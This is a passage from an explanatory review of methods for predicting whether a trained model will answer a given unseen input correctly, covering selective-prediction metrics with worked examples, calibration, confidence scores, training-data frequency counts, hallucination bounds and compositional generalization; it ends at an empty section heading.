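# Predicting in advance which unseen inputs a trained model will handle correctly

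## Predicting success on one input: the task and how it is scored

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs fit a body of training data. Developers then try the model on test data not used in training and usually report the share of inputs it got right. Predicting success on a single input instead means judging whether the model will be right about one new photograph, patient record or question, without having the correct answer to check against. Researchers have worked on this problem under several names, including selective prediction, failure detection and uncertainty estimation. The idea of a classifier that declines doubtful cases goes back at least to C. K. Chow's 1957 paper on machines that recognise characters.

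A model's average accuracy is of little help in predicting which inputs it will handle correctly. If all one knows is that a model answers 80% of test questions correctly, the best forecast for every new question is an 80% chance of success, which gives no reason to trust one answer more than another. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for predictors of this kind, illustrates the problem with two imaginary driving systems. One always detects pedestrians in daylight but often misses them at night. The other has a better overall record but fails at random. The first is safer because its operators know when to put a human in charge.

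### The task

Write m for the trained model, x for an input and m(x) for the model's output. A reliability score g gives each input a number, g(x), that should be higher when the model is more likely to be right. Together with a threshold t it yields a simple rule, which Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, use as the common form of the whole field:

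- If g(x) ≥ t, accept the input and use m(x).
- If g(x) < t, flag the input and send it to a fallback, such as human review, a simpler system or a safe stop.

The score can be any number, not just a probability. For image classifiers, it is often the probability that the classifier gives its top answer. The rule also assumes that an output is either right or wrong, which suits a multiple-choice question better than a summary or a long piece of code. Hsu, Braylan and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks*, therefore predict a graded quality score with an interval around it. Most papers score outputs only as right or wrong.

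Three rates describe the effect of a threshold. The acceptance rate is the share of inputs that the system does not flag (called coverage in papers on selective prediction). The accepted-error rate is the share of accepted inputs that the model gets wrong (selective risk in the same papers). The missed-error rate is the share of the model's errors that the system does not flag. Raising the threshold lowers the acceptance rate and, if the score is informative, the accepted-error rate. In a typical case from *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018), a network misclassified about 29% of test images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories. Accepting only the half with the highest scores reduced the error rate among accepted images to about 6%.

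### Ten inputs, worked through

Suppose ten inputs are ranked from the highest reliability score to the lowest, and the model's answers, in that order, are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong. The overall error rate is 40%. Each row below corresponds to one input and shows what happens if the threshold is just below its score, so that the system accepts that input and every input ranked above it.

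| Inputs accepted | Last accepted answer | Accepted-error rate | Missed-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | right | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | right | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | wrong | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | right | 20% | 25% |
| 6 | right | 17% | 25% |
| 7 | wrong | 29% | 50% |
| 8 | right | 25% | 50% |
| 9 | wrong | 33% | 75% |
| 10 | wrong | 40% | 100% |

Accepting the top five halves the error rate, from 40% to 20%. The one remaining error is at rank four, above three correct answers. Errors that score higher than correct answers matter most in practice. A threshold strict enough to exclude this one accepts only three inputs and sends half of the correct answers to the fallback.

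AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the score separates successes from failures without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. The example has six successes and four failures, so there are 24 pairs. The first three successes outrank all four failures, giving 12 correctly ordered pairs. The successes at ranks five and six each outrank three failures, and the one at rank eight outranks two. The total is 20 of 24, so the AUROC is about 0.83. A predictor that repeats the model's average accuracy gives every input the same score, so all pairs are ties and its AUROC is 0.5, whether the average is 80% or 99%.

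AUROC takes no account of how often the model fails. Geifman and colleagues proposed a measure that does, the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, which is the mean of the accepted-error rates over all thresholds. For the ten inputs it is

(0 + 0 + 0 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 2/7 + 2/8 + 3/9 + 4/10) / 10 ≈ 0.19.

A lower AURC is better. A random ordering would average 0.40 here, and a perfect one, which ranks all four errors last, would still score 0.11 because the model does make those errors. On a large test set with overall error rate r, the best possible AURC is about r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r). AURC figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same formula. Jaeger and colleagues, for example, interpolate between neighbouring thresholds, which gives 0.17 on the same list.

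The two measures are close relatives. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, for two models of equal accuracy, one has the better ROC curve throughout if and only if it has the better risk-coverage curve throughout. They can part company when the curves cross, and then AURC puts great weight on errors at the very top. Move the error at rank four of the example up to rank one, and AUROC drops to 17/24 while AURC nearly doubles, to 0.37. Instead raise the error at rank nine to rank five, and AUROC drops to the same 17/24, but AURC reaches only 0.24. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, regard this as a defect. They divide the number of accepted errors by all inputs, where AURC divides by the accepted ones only, and average that over thresholds. With accuracy a, the result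 depends on AUROC and accuracy alone:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)².

The original list scores 0.12 and both altered lists score 0.15. When Traub and colleagues re-ranked 13 reliability scores by the new measure, the top three changed on five of six datasets. Someone who plans to accept only a small, very safe fraction of inputs might still prefer a measure that penalizes errors at the top of the list.

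### Calibration is not ranking

Many reliability scores are meant as probabilities, so they can also be tested for calibration. A score is well calibrated if, for example, the model is right on 80% of the inputs that get 0.8. To measure the calibration error, one groups inputs with similar scores, finds the gap between each group's mean score and its share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size.

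A score can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for choosing among inputs. If all ten inputs in the example get a score of 0.6, the calibration error is zero because the model is right on 60% of them, but the AUROC is only 0.5. If the inputs instead keep their original order and get scores of 0.99, 0.98 and so on down to 0.90, the AUROC is still 0.83, but the mean score is 0.945 and the calibration error, with all ten in one group, is 0.345. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them without changing their order does not affect it. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) relies on this property to evaluate a predictor whose raw output is not a probability.

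The same split appears in measurements. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) compares several scores for a DeepSeek model on 99 trivia questions. One of them, P(True), is the probability the model assigns, after answering, to its answer being true. It averaged 0.776 while the model was right on 90.9% of the questions, so its calibration error was high, at 0.133. Another score, labelled "support", was better calibrated, with an error of 0.064. P(True) was better at ranking, with an AUROC of 0.920 against 0.765 for support. Only nine answers were wrong, so the AUROC figures are rough, but the gap between them is wide.

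To set a threshold, it is enough that the scores rank inputs well. As Jaeger and colleagues point out, one can use held-out data with known answers to pick the threshold that flags 20% of inputs, or one that leaves at most 5% errors among the accepted inputs. Under suitable assumptions, such a threshold comes with a statistical guarantee. Calibration matters when someone has to use the score itself as a probability. Suppose a wrong answer costs C, a review costs R, and review always finds the right answer. Accepting is then worthwhile when the probability of success is at least 1 − R/C. An operator for whom errors cost ten times as much as reviews should therefore accept at 0.9 and above, but this calculation works only if the model is correct on about 90% of the inputs scored 0.9.

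The Brier score rewards both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. A constant forecast of 80% for a model with 80% accuracy scores 0.16, which may look good. Robert Winkler's rescaled version gives zero to any predictor that just repeats the average, and a negative number to anything worse. A predictor can get a perfect Brier score on a model that always fails, so Pacchiardi and colleagues score the model and its predictor as a pair. In their example, a pair with 66% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.132 ranks below one with 50% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.029, because the second pair can accept more inputs within a fixed error tolerance.

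### Before the answer or after it

A prediction can be made from the input alone, before the model produces anything, or afterwards, when the output is also available. *CALIBER* (2026) treats these as two different probabilities. The before-answer probability is P(c = 1 | x), where x is the input and c = 1 means the model's answer is correct. The after-answer probability is also conditional on the model's reasoning and answer. The two can differ even for a perfect predictor, because language models usually generate text partly at random. If a model solves a problem on seven attempts out of ten, the best possible before-answer score is 0.7, whereas an after-answer score could in principle be near 1 for the correct attempts and near 0 for the incorrect ones.

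Seeing the answer improves the prediction, by an amount that varies with the subject. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) asked commercial and open models to state their confidence before and after answering, on 1,800 samples per domain. The later statement was better in nearly all settings, mostly by a modest margin, with the largest gains in mathematics. The most striking result is in *Beyond Calibration* (2026), where the AUROC of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics was 0.500 before solving, the same as guessing, and 0.791 afterwards. For factual recall the improvement was small, which makes sense if a model either has a fact or lacks it, and working through the question adds little.

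A score can also come from a model's internal activations instead of its self-reports. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained a small extra network to read the activations of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model. AUROC rose from 0.785 before the answer to 0.884 after it in one domain, and from 0.650 to 0.725 in another. The early score took 25 to 44 milliseconds, while the late one took tens to hundreds of seconds because the model first had to write its response. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) computed a score partway through, applying a probe (a simple classifier that takes activations as input) 48 tokens, or a few dozen words, into the model's reasoning. Among responses that had not yet stated an answer, the probe predicted eventual correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, though the test set had only 45 failures.

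Predicting success before the model runs avoids running a model that will fail and allows a different system to take the input from the start. Pacchiardi and colleagues also bar their predictors from using the model's outputs because training on human feedback can make answers more persuasive without making them more correct, which could mislead a predictor that used them.

A prediction can draw on three sources of information, which are the training data, the trained model, and a record of graded past results. The training data can be searched for examples that resemble the new input or contain the facts it calls for. The model's parameters, and the representation it computes for an input (the vector of internal activations), may show whether the input is similar to those it was trained on. The graded results can be used to train an assessor, a second model that predicts the first one's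 successes. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues combine the last two sources. They record a model's activations at the end of each question, average them separately for questions it later got right and wrong, and score a new question by its position along the line between the two averages. A line fitted on trivia questions also predicted success on questions about cities and birth years, but it did little better than chance on the word problems of GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark.

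### Three reasons for being wrong

Errors that look alike in a test score can have different origins, and no single method suits them all.

Some errors come from noise in the task. The input may lack the information needed to determine the answer, as in a blurred photograph, or the official answer may be doubtful. When Traub and colleagues examined the most confident errors of two methods on CIFAR-10, another standard image collection, they found ambiguous or wrongly labelled pictures, so some confident errors on benchmarks are due to wrong labels. More training data would not remove these errors, and a human reviewer may do no better than the model.

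Other errors come from missing data. Jaeger and colleagues give the example of a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears and is shown an ape of a breed absent from its training pictures. A person would recognize it as an ape, and the model might have learned to do so from a few more examples. If the picture shows a house number instead, neither class is correct, and only flagging the input can prevent an error.

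The third origin is a wrongly learned rule. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous, so ink was strong evidence of cancer in the training pictures, but the ink is absent from lesions that no doctor has marked. The network had plenty of training data and fitted it well. A second network trained in the same way would probably learn the same rule, and a reliability score from either network may be high on inputs where the rule gives the wrong answer.

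In theory, scores could tell these origins apart, because some measure noise and others measure the model's ignorance. Jaeger and colleagues tested one of each. As expected, the noise measure generally did better on test data from the same source as the training data, but the ignorance measure showed no corresponding advantage on shifted data. A low score is a reason to flag an input, but on this evidence it is a poor guide to what is wrong with it.

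### Many functions fit the same data

Behind the second and third kinds of error lies a fact about learning from examples in general. Suppose a function f fits the training examples at the points x₁, …, xₙ. Then so does

f(x) + k · (x − x₁)(x − x₂) ⋯ (x − xₙ)

for every number k, because the added term is zero at each training point. At any other point, a suitable k produces any value one likes. The examples alone therefore impose nothing on a new input. What narrows the choice is the learning procedure's preference for some functions over others, its inductive bias, which comes from the architecture, the optimiser, the order of the data and much else. AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists how such choices shape behaviour on new kinds of input among its open problems.

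Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, call a prediction underdetermined when many different predictions are equally consistent with the training data, the model architecture and the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces). They trained 20 networks that differed only in their random starting point on a noisy sine wave, with data only from −1 to 0 and from 1 to 2. The networks' curves spread widely beyond the outer ends of the data but agreed much more closely between 0 and 1, which also had no training data.

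Training data can leave a whole rule undetermined, as well as single values. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to classify strings of parentheses. The training strings were consistent with two rules for a "valid" string, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and the other requiring proper nesting. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. The researchers then tested them on out-of-distribution strings, meaning strings from a different source than the training examples. These had equal numbers but faulty nesting, so the two rules gave opposite answers. Scored by the nesting rule, one cluster of models got near 0% and another scored high, while a few models relied on the first symbol alone.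 The number of layers and the strength of regularisation (a penalty on large parameters) had the most effect on these results, and the random seed also had some. The differences could not be seen from the 99% test accuracy. The training data did not determine which rule was correct either, and one cluster was right only because the researchers chose to count nesting as correct.

Toy tasks exaggerate the effect by design, but D'Amour and colleagues also found it in production-grade systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records. Models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, performed similarly on ordinary test data but differently on tests of specific weaknesses.

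A model can still be right on an underdetermined input where others would be wrong, and a group of models can agree on a wrong answer, as they might about unmarked skin lesions. A safety engineer would like to detect a broader class, unsupported inputs, for which the training data give no good reason to expect the learned behaviour to be right. An input can be unsupported because fitted models disagree about it or because they share a rule that does not hold there.

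## How often the training data contains what an input needs

The simplest way to use training data as a predictor is to count. If a question depends on one fact, and the model's training corpus (the body of text it learned from) states that fact in thousands of documents, the model will probably answer correctly. If no document states it, the model will probably have to guess. The method has three steps:

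1. Identify what the question depends on. For "Where was Marie Curie born?" this is a pair of entities, Marie Curie and Warsaw.
2. Count it in the corpus, for example as the number of documents that mention both.
3. Use the count as a reliability score. To turn the score into a flag, choose a threshold on questions with known answers.

Counting documents that mention both Curie and Warsaw only approximates how often the training data gives her birthplace, since a document can mention both without saying she was born there. Counting the pair also requires knowing the correct answer, which researchers have only for questions that are already marked. Someone with a new question can count only the question's words, or wait for the model to reply and count the reply.

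Three early studies showed that frequency matters. Razeghi and colleagues (2022) found that language models did better on arithmetic problems when the numbers in them were common in the training corpus. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) counted the training documents relevant to each of a set of factual questions, and found that accuracy was lower on questions with fewer relevant documents. McCoy and colleagues (2024) found a related effect of output probability. Models were more accurate when the correct output was probable text, even on tasks with a fixed rule, such as decoding a simple cipher. Later studies have counted more carefully in fully open corpora, and their data can be used to check how well a count predicts whether a model will answer a particular question correctly.

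### Counts and accuracy in open corpora

In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) studied nanochat, a family of small language models trained on 97 million openly available web documents. For each of 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, they retrieved the 100 best keyword matches and kept the documents that contained the correct answer as a string. Because strings often match by coincidence, another language model then checked whether the surrounding text answered the question. For example, the answer to a question about a basketball champion was South Carolina, but the matching document only reported another team's loss to South Carolina. String matching alone found support for 73.9% of the questions, and the check reduced this to 66.2%.

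A nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters gave the exact answer to 19.6% of the supported questions and 0.8% of the unsupported ones. It almost always failed when the corpus lacked what a question needed, and usually failed even when the corpus contained it. These figures imply an AUROC of about 0.68 for the label "supported" used alone as a reliability score, because the label applies to 98% of the questions the model answered correctly but also to 61% of those it got wrong.

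Gu and colleagues then sorted the supported questions by the number of verified documents: 1 to 5, 6 to 20, 21 to 50, and over 50. Most questions fell into the two lowest groups. In the models with 1.9 and 2.2 billion parameters, accuracy more than doubled from the lowest group to the highest. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, showed no such rise and got almost nothing right, so models can differ in accuracy even when the document count is the same.

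String searches also miss facts that are worded differently and return false matches. Text may call the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, "Buffalo", "The Bills" or "the team", but "Buffalo" can also mean the city. To address this, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, tagged 400 million entity mentions in English Wikipedia, including pronouns and descriptions. They trained 12 models of up to 1 billion parameters on the tagged corpus. The precision of their entity search stayed above 97% however many passages it returned, while the precision of a case-insensitive search for all of an entity's known names fell to 27%.

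PopQA is a quiz about entities of varying fame. With these cleaner counts, the best predictor tested for accuracy on PopQA was the number of passages that mention both a question's subject and its answer. This number tracked accuracy more closely than mentions of either one alone or Wikipedia page views, a common measure of fame. The models reached 66% accuracy on questions whose subject and answer often appear together, compared with 7.4% on the whole quiz. Larger models did better on pairs found in at least 100 passages, but little better on rarer pairs.

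Even good counts of how often a fact appeared in the training data left much unexplained. Between checkpoints, the 1-billion-parameter model learned some facts that had appeared in only 1 to 10 passages and forgot others that had appeared in more than 1,000. Wording may partly explain this, since among the most frequent facts, those the model got right had more often appeared with both entities explicitly named than those it got wrong.

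### A strong average and a weak flag

Data from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, show that a count may be little help in predicting one answer, even when counts correlate strongly with recall. They tested OLMo-7B, an open model, on 1,197 facts in 12 languages and counted the training documents in which each fact's subject and object appear together. The correlation between the logarithm of the count and the probability of recall was 0.95 after 125 billion tokens (word pieces) of training and 0.93 after about 1.7 trillion.

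Liu and colleagues then looked for the count in each language that best separated recalled facts from the others. The table compares this threshold with a constant guess, which predicts the more common outcome, success or failure, for every fact. The figures exclude facts whose names are identical in another of the languages.

| Language | Facts | Constant guess right | Count threshold right |
|---|---|---|---|
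| English | 914 | 747 (81.7%) | 751 (82.2%) |
| French | 943 | 570 (60.4%) | 588 (62.4%) |
| Spanish | 933 | 497 (53.3%) | 546 (58.5%) |
| Russian | 1,084 | 748 (69.0%) | 761 (70.2%) |
| Arabic | 1,197 | 987 (82.5%) | 988 (82.5%) |

In English, predicting from the count is right on four more of the 914 facts than always making the same guess. If used to flag errors, this threshold would accept 98% of the facts and miss 156 of the 167 errors (93%). Spanish shows the largest gain of the 12 languages, about five percentage points. These figures overstate how well the count predicts, because Liu and colleagues chose and scored each threshold on the same facts.

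The correlation of 0.93 is compatible with this because it concerns the share of facts recalled at a given frequency, pooled over all the languages. Averaging hides the differences between facts of equal frequency, which a flag has to predict. In Arabic, the threshold is right 82.5% of the time because it predicts failure for nearly everything, and it misses 209 of the 210 facts that the model did recall. Liu and colleagues attribute most such cases to transfer from English, where the same facts are common. A low count in one language is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the fact.

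Word statistics, too, look strongest when the target is an average. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, compared the word frequencies P of a training corpus with the word frequencies Q of a benchmark, using the cross-entropy

−Σ Q(w) log P(w),

where the sum runs over the benchmark's words w. A lower value means that the corpus gives more weight to the words the benchmark uses. Kim and colleagues trained models with 3.36 billion parameters on three corpora, and on all eight benchmarks they compared, the corpora with lower cross-entropy gave higher accuracy. They also intervened. From a single corpus they kept smaller and smaller shares, chosen to match seven target benchmarks, and trained new models on the same number of tokens from each. Accuracy on the targets rose by about 14 percentage points per bit of cross-entropy removed, while four other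 benchmarks showed no trend. This is good evidence that the match between corpus and test affects accuracy. It ranks corpora, however, and gives no score to a single question.

### Adding phrase counts to the model's own probabilities

Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, tested a version of the method that does not need the correct answer. They used RedPajama-INCITE, an open model family, and 1.3 trillion tokens of its training corpus. To search the corpus, they built a suffix array, an index that sorts every position in the text by what follows it, so that finding a phrase takes only a few dozen steps. For each question, they averaged the corpus counts of its phrases of one to five tokens, and also counted key phrases that GPT-4o picked out. They counted phrases in the model's reply in much the same way.

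The rival predictor needs no corpus. It is the average log-probability that the model assigned to the tokens of its own reply,

(1/n) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where x is the question and y₁ to yₙ are the reply. This is a practical form of the output-probability effect. McCoy and colleagues looked at how likely the correct output was, which nobody knows in advance, whereas this score uses the output that the model actually produced.

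Counts of the question's phrases in the training data, used alone, predicted correct answers with an AUROC of only about 0.6 on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and NQ-Open. They had no measurable predictive value on CoQA, where the answer comes from a supplied passage. The log-probability of the reply was the best single predictor throughout. Replies with very high counts were often wrong because they were stock phrases. Among less frequent replies, a higher count went with a better chance of being right.

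Zhang and colleagues then gave small classifiers both log-probabilities and phrase counts to tell right replies from wrong ones. The sets had equal numbers of each, so guessing would score 0.5. For the 7-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA, a decision tree five levels deep had a test accuracy of 0.766 with log-probabilities alone and 0.782 with phrase counts added. This gain is smaller than the standard deviations over five runs, which were 0.017 and 0.021. Adding the counts raised a small neural network's accuracy from 0.776 to 0.781. When the researchers instead used the counts to compute how predictable each token was from the few before it, the tree scored 0.761, slightly lower than with log-probabilities alone.

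The counts seem to help more on NQ-Open, where adding them raised the accuracy of a tree of the same depth from 0.600 to 0.739. But the spreads are about 0.07 and 0.06, and a plain threshold on log-probability scored 0.642, which suggests that the trees had too few examples to learn from. Part of the benefit was also unrelated to knowledge. One branch of a tree isolated 57 wrong replies, and the examples that Zhang and colleagues print from it contain only "Q:", copied from the format of the prompt. Catching such replies is useful, but a much simpler rule would do it. With the 3-billion-parameter model, adding the counts lowered the tree's accuracy on NQ-Open from 0.586 to 0.559.

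Long phrases are often missing from even a very large corpus. Zhang and colleagues found every individual token of the TriviaQA and NQ-Open questions in the corpus, and nearly every pair. Of the four-token phrases, 15% were absent for TriviaQA and 21% for NQ-Open, and at five tokens the shares rose to 32% and 44%. Even ordinary phrases can be missing, such as "asked king to send him". A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five tokens, but a corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens can contain at most 1.3 × 10¹² of them. Most five-token phrases still appear because people use only a tiny part of the possible sequences, but each added token also multiplies the number of sensible ones.

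A phrase long enough to identify a fact may have a count of zero simply because long phrases rarely recur word for word. Shorter phrases can be counted more reliably, but they seldom identify the fact. Models also regularly handle word sequences they have never seen by combining familiar parts, and phrase counts don't measure this ability.

### The singleton bound

Counts support a firmer claim about a model's overall error rate. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) considers arbitrary facts, which no one could work out from a rule, such as a stranger's birthday or lunch. Its result concerns base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't been trained further to act as assistants. Roughly, the share of arbitrary facts that appear exactly once in the training data is a lower bound on the rate at which the model will produce false ones.

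Suppose a corpus contains 1,000,000 statements of birthdays. Of these, 200,000 are singletons, each the only mention of that person's birthday. The other 800,000 repeat the birthdays of 100,000 better-known people, eight times each. The singleton share is 20% because it counts statements, although two-thirds of the people are singletons. If one statement is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining corpus does not contain that person's birthday. By the same reasoning, the next statement drawn from the same source has about a 20% chance of giving a birthday that is not in the corpus. Statisticians have known this as the Good-Turing estimate since 1953.

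A base model trained to match its source will also put about 20% of its probability on birthdays it has not seen. The data gives no way to tell which of these are true, and each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so nearly all of that 20% will go to false birthdays.

Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training data:

false-statement rate ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − 300 · (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

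where n is the number of training documents. Calibration here has a special sense. Among the statements that the model generates with a given probability, the average frequency in the source must equal that probability. If the model is perfectly calibrated, n is a million and each truth has a million false alternatives, as it might for who ate what, where, when and why, the bound is 0.20 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 19%. For birthdays, the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, and this version of the bound gives nothing.

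A later argument does cover birthdays. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, connect generating text to a yes-or-no task, which is to judge whether a statement is valid. Their imagined test is half valid statements and half random false ones, and the model accepts a statement if it gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that

err ≥ 2 · err_class − (valid statements / false statements) − δ,

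where err is the share of generated statements that are false, err_class is the share of the test that the model misjudges, and δ measures miscalibration. In the birthday corpus, unseen birthdays make up 20% of the valid half, which is 10% of the test. A model that rejects every unseen birthday misjudges those 10%, and twice 10% is 20%. Subtracting 1/364 leaves about 19.7% for a calibrated model. Kalai and colleagues also extend the result to models that respond to prompts and can say "I don't know".

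The 2023 version assumes that the training documents are independent draws from an unchanging source, that each contains at most one fact, that every stated fact is true, and that there is no prompt. It also assumes that unseen statements are about equally likely to be true and, separately, that none is likely to appear far more often than the average one. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without this limit on frequency, the error term grows with the size of the corpus until the bound rules nothing out. The same paper distinguishes two consequences when the share of missing facts exceeds the error term. A calibrated model must produce some falsehoods, and it does so at a rate roughly equal to the share of missing facts.

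Developers can give up calibration more easily than the other assumptions. A model that only repeats birthdays from its corpus makes no errors. It gives no probability to unseen birthdays, which have 20% of the probability in the source, so δ is 0.2 and the bound drops to zero. Training after the base stage moves models some way in this direction. Kalai and Vempala reproduce OpenAI's measurements showing that GPT-4 was less well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam after such training. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because most benchmarks give no credit for answering "I don't know".

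The theorem's main limitation for flagging inputs is that it bounds an error rate without identifying which questions will fail. The predicted errors concern facts missing from the corpus, and singletons only help estimate how many such facts there are. Flagging the singletons themselves would be a mistake, because their facts are in the corpus and the model may well recall them. A low singleton share does not guarantee accuracy either. Kalai and Vempala suppose that most article titles appear several times in a large corpus, so their argument gives no reason to expect models to invent references, yet models became notorious for it.

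### Where counting breaks down

Frequency measures how often a model has seen a claim, and people repeat false claims too. Kalai and Vempala list falsehoods in the training text, which other researchers call imitative falsehoods, among the known causes of model errors. Each repetition of a popular myth raises the count and makes the model more likely to reproduce it, so a reliability score based on counts is highest where the model has learned the error most firmly. The problem is worse when the correct answer is unknown and one counts the model's own reply instead. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia, the incorrect pair "Australia, Sydney" will have an enormous count. Outdated facts cause the same problem, since a long-serving official may have far more mentions than their successor.

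Most leading developers do not publish their training corpora, so outsiders cannot count how often anything appears in them. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tried to infer frequencies from a model's internal activations. A model goes through many nonlinear steps to complete "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". For some relations, though, a single linear formula, Ws + b, approximates the computation well for nearly every subject, where s is the representation of the subject and W and b are fitted to eight examples. These formulas worked better for relations whose subjects and objects often occur together in the training data, with a correlation of 0.82.

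They then trained a regression to estimate a term's frequency in the training data from the quality of the linear formula. For relations held out of the fit, its estimate of how often the object appeared was within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. When the regression was fitted on OLMo-7B and applied to GPT-J, it was within a factor of ten for 65% of objects, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. When it was fitted on GPT-J and applied to OLMo-7B, the figures were 49% and 41%. Individual estimates could be far off. Princess Diana was mentioned 27,094 times, but the regression estimated 5,826 from a prompt about Prince William and 131 from one about Prince Harry.

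Inferring frequencies this way has two drawbacks for predicting success. Accuracy tracks the pair's frequency most closely, but the method barely beat the average at inferring it, with 68% against 67% when applied to OLMo. Computing some of the method's inputs also requires the correct answer. Inferred frequencies may help show what kinds of text went into a closed model, but they are a poor basis for flagging a new question.

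Many systems search for documents and put them in the prompt, so the relevant text may be there even if the training corpus lacks it. In Gu and colleagues' tests, a passage containing the answer raised the 1.9-billion-parameter model's exact-match accuracy on supported questions from 19.6% to 46.8%. Training data still made a difference on SQuAD, a reading test that supplies the passage, where the same model scored 67.2% on questions whose answers were in its corpus and 55.4% on the rest. For another model of this size, accuracy as judged by a language model fell from 49.2% with the answer passage alone to 37.8% when four irrelevant passages separated it from the question. A count for such a system would therefore have to include all the retrieved text, both relevant and irrelevant.

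The method is least suited to tasks that require working something out. Kalai and Vempala contrast arbitrary facts with systematic ones such as 572 < 120523, which a model can get right by learning the rule, even if that comparison never appeared in its corpus. Razeghi and colleagues' results show that familiar numbers can still help. But Kim and colleagues' word statistics failed to rank corpora correctly on an arithmetic benchmark and on tests of grammar and of languages other than English. Low counts can also mislead in factual tasks. Given five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although a star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average in some two trillion tokens. For a proof or a program, it is unclear what to count, since each step may be familiar even when the whole is new.

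## Whether the training data covers the combination an input requires

An input can be new even when every part of it is familiar. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) gives an example in which a model learns to turn English commands into action codes. The training data contain "jump twice after run", which becomes RUN JUMP JUMP, and "run and turn left", which becomes RUN LTURN. The command "jump twice and turn left" never occurs in training, but a model that had learned what each word does would output JUMP JUMP LTURN. Researchers call this ability compositional generalization. Structural accounts try to predict which new combinations a model will handle based on which parts occur together in the training data.

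### Every component seen somewhere

*Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2023) gives the weakest requirement. It describes each input by a list of components, z = (z₁, …, z_K). Training data have compositional support for a set of test inputs if every value that each component takes in testing also occurs for that component in training, even if the combinations differ.

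A simple case shows why this might be enough. Suppose the correct output is a sum, f(a, b) = φ₁(a) + φ₂(b), and the training data pair every a with one fixed b₀ and every b with one fixed a₀. Then

f(a, b) = f(a, b₀) + f(a₀, b) − f(a₀, b₀),

so three training examples determine the answer for any new pair. But a learner that does not know the output is a sum has no reason to combine them this way.

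Wiedemer and colleagues trained networks to draw two simple shapes from a description of their positions, sizes and colours. In training, one shape varied while the other stayed in a base configuration. An ordinary network drew pictures of this kind well, with an R² of 0.948 (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always drawing the average picture), but its R² over all combinations was −0.50. A network built to draw each shape separately and then overlay them scored 0.951 over all combinations.

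They also proved that a model that combines components in the same way as the true process, and fits the training distribution exactly, is right on every new combination if the data have compositional support and meet some further conditions. The main further condition is that the combinations vary enough to expose each component fully. If the front shape always hides the same corner of the back shape, no amount of data will show what is in that corner. When the researchers removed a range of positions from the training data, errors appeared in exactly that range. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since another network that violated them generalized even better.

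For models without such a built-in design, having seen each component once is a poor predictor of success on new combinations. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026), small training sets containing every component still led to low success rates on new tasks. Choosing training tasks so that pairs of components occurred together helped. Robots trained on a quarter of the 64 possible tasks, chosen this way, succeeded on 78.2% of attempts at unseen tasks, compared with 78.6% overall after training on all 64. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) similarly found that, for a fixed number of training images, showing image generators more distinct combinations raised their accuracy on new ones, while showing them more images of each combination did not.

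### Swapping equivalent fragments

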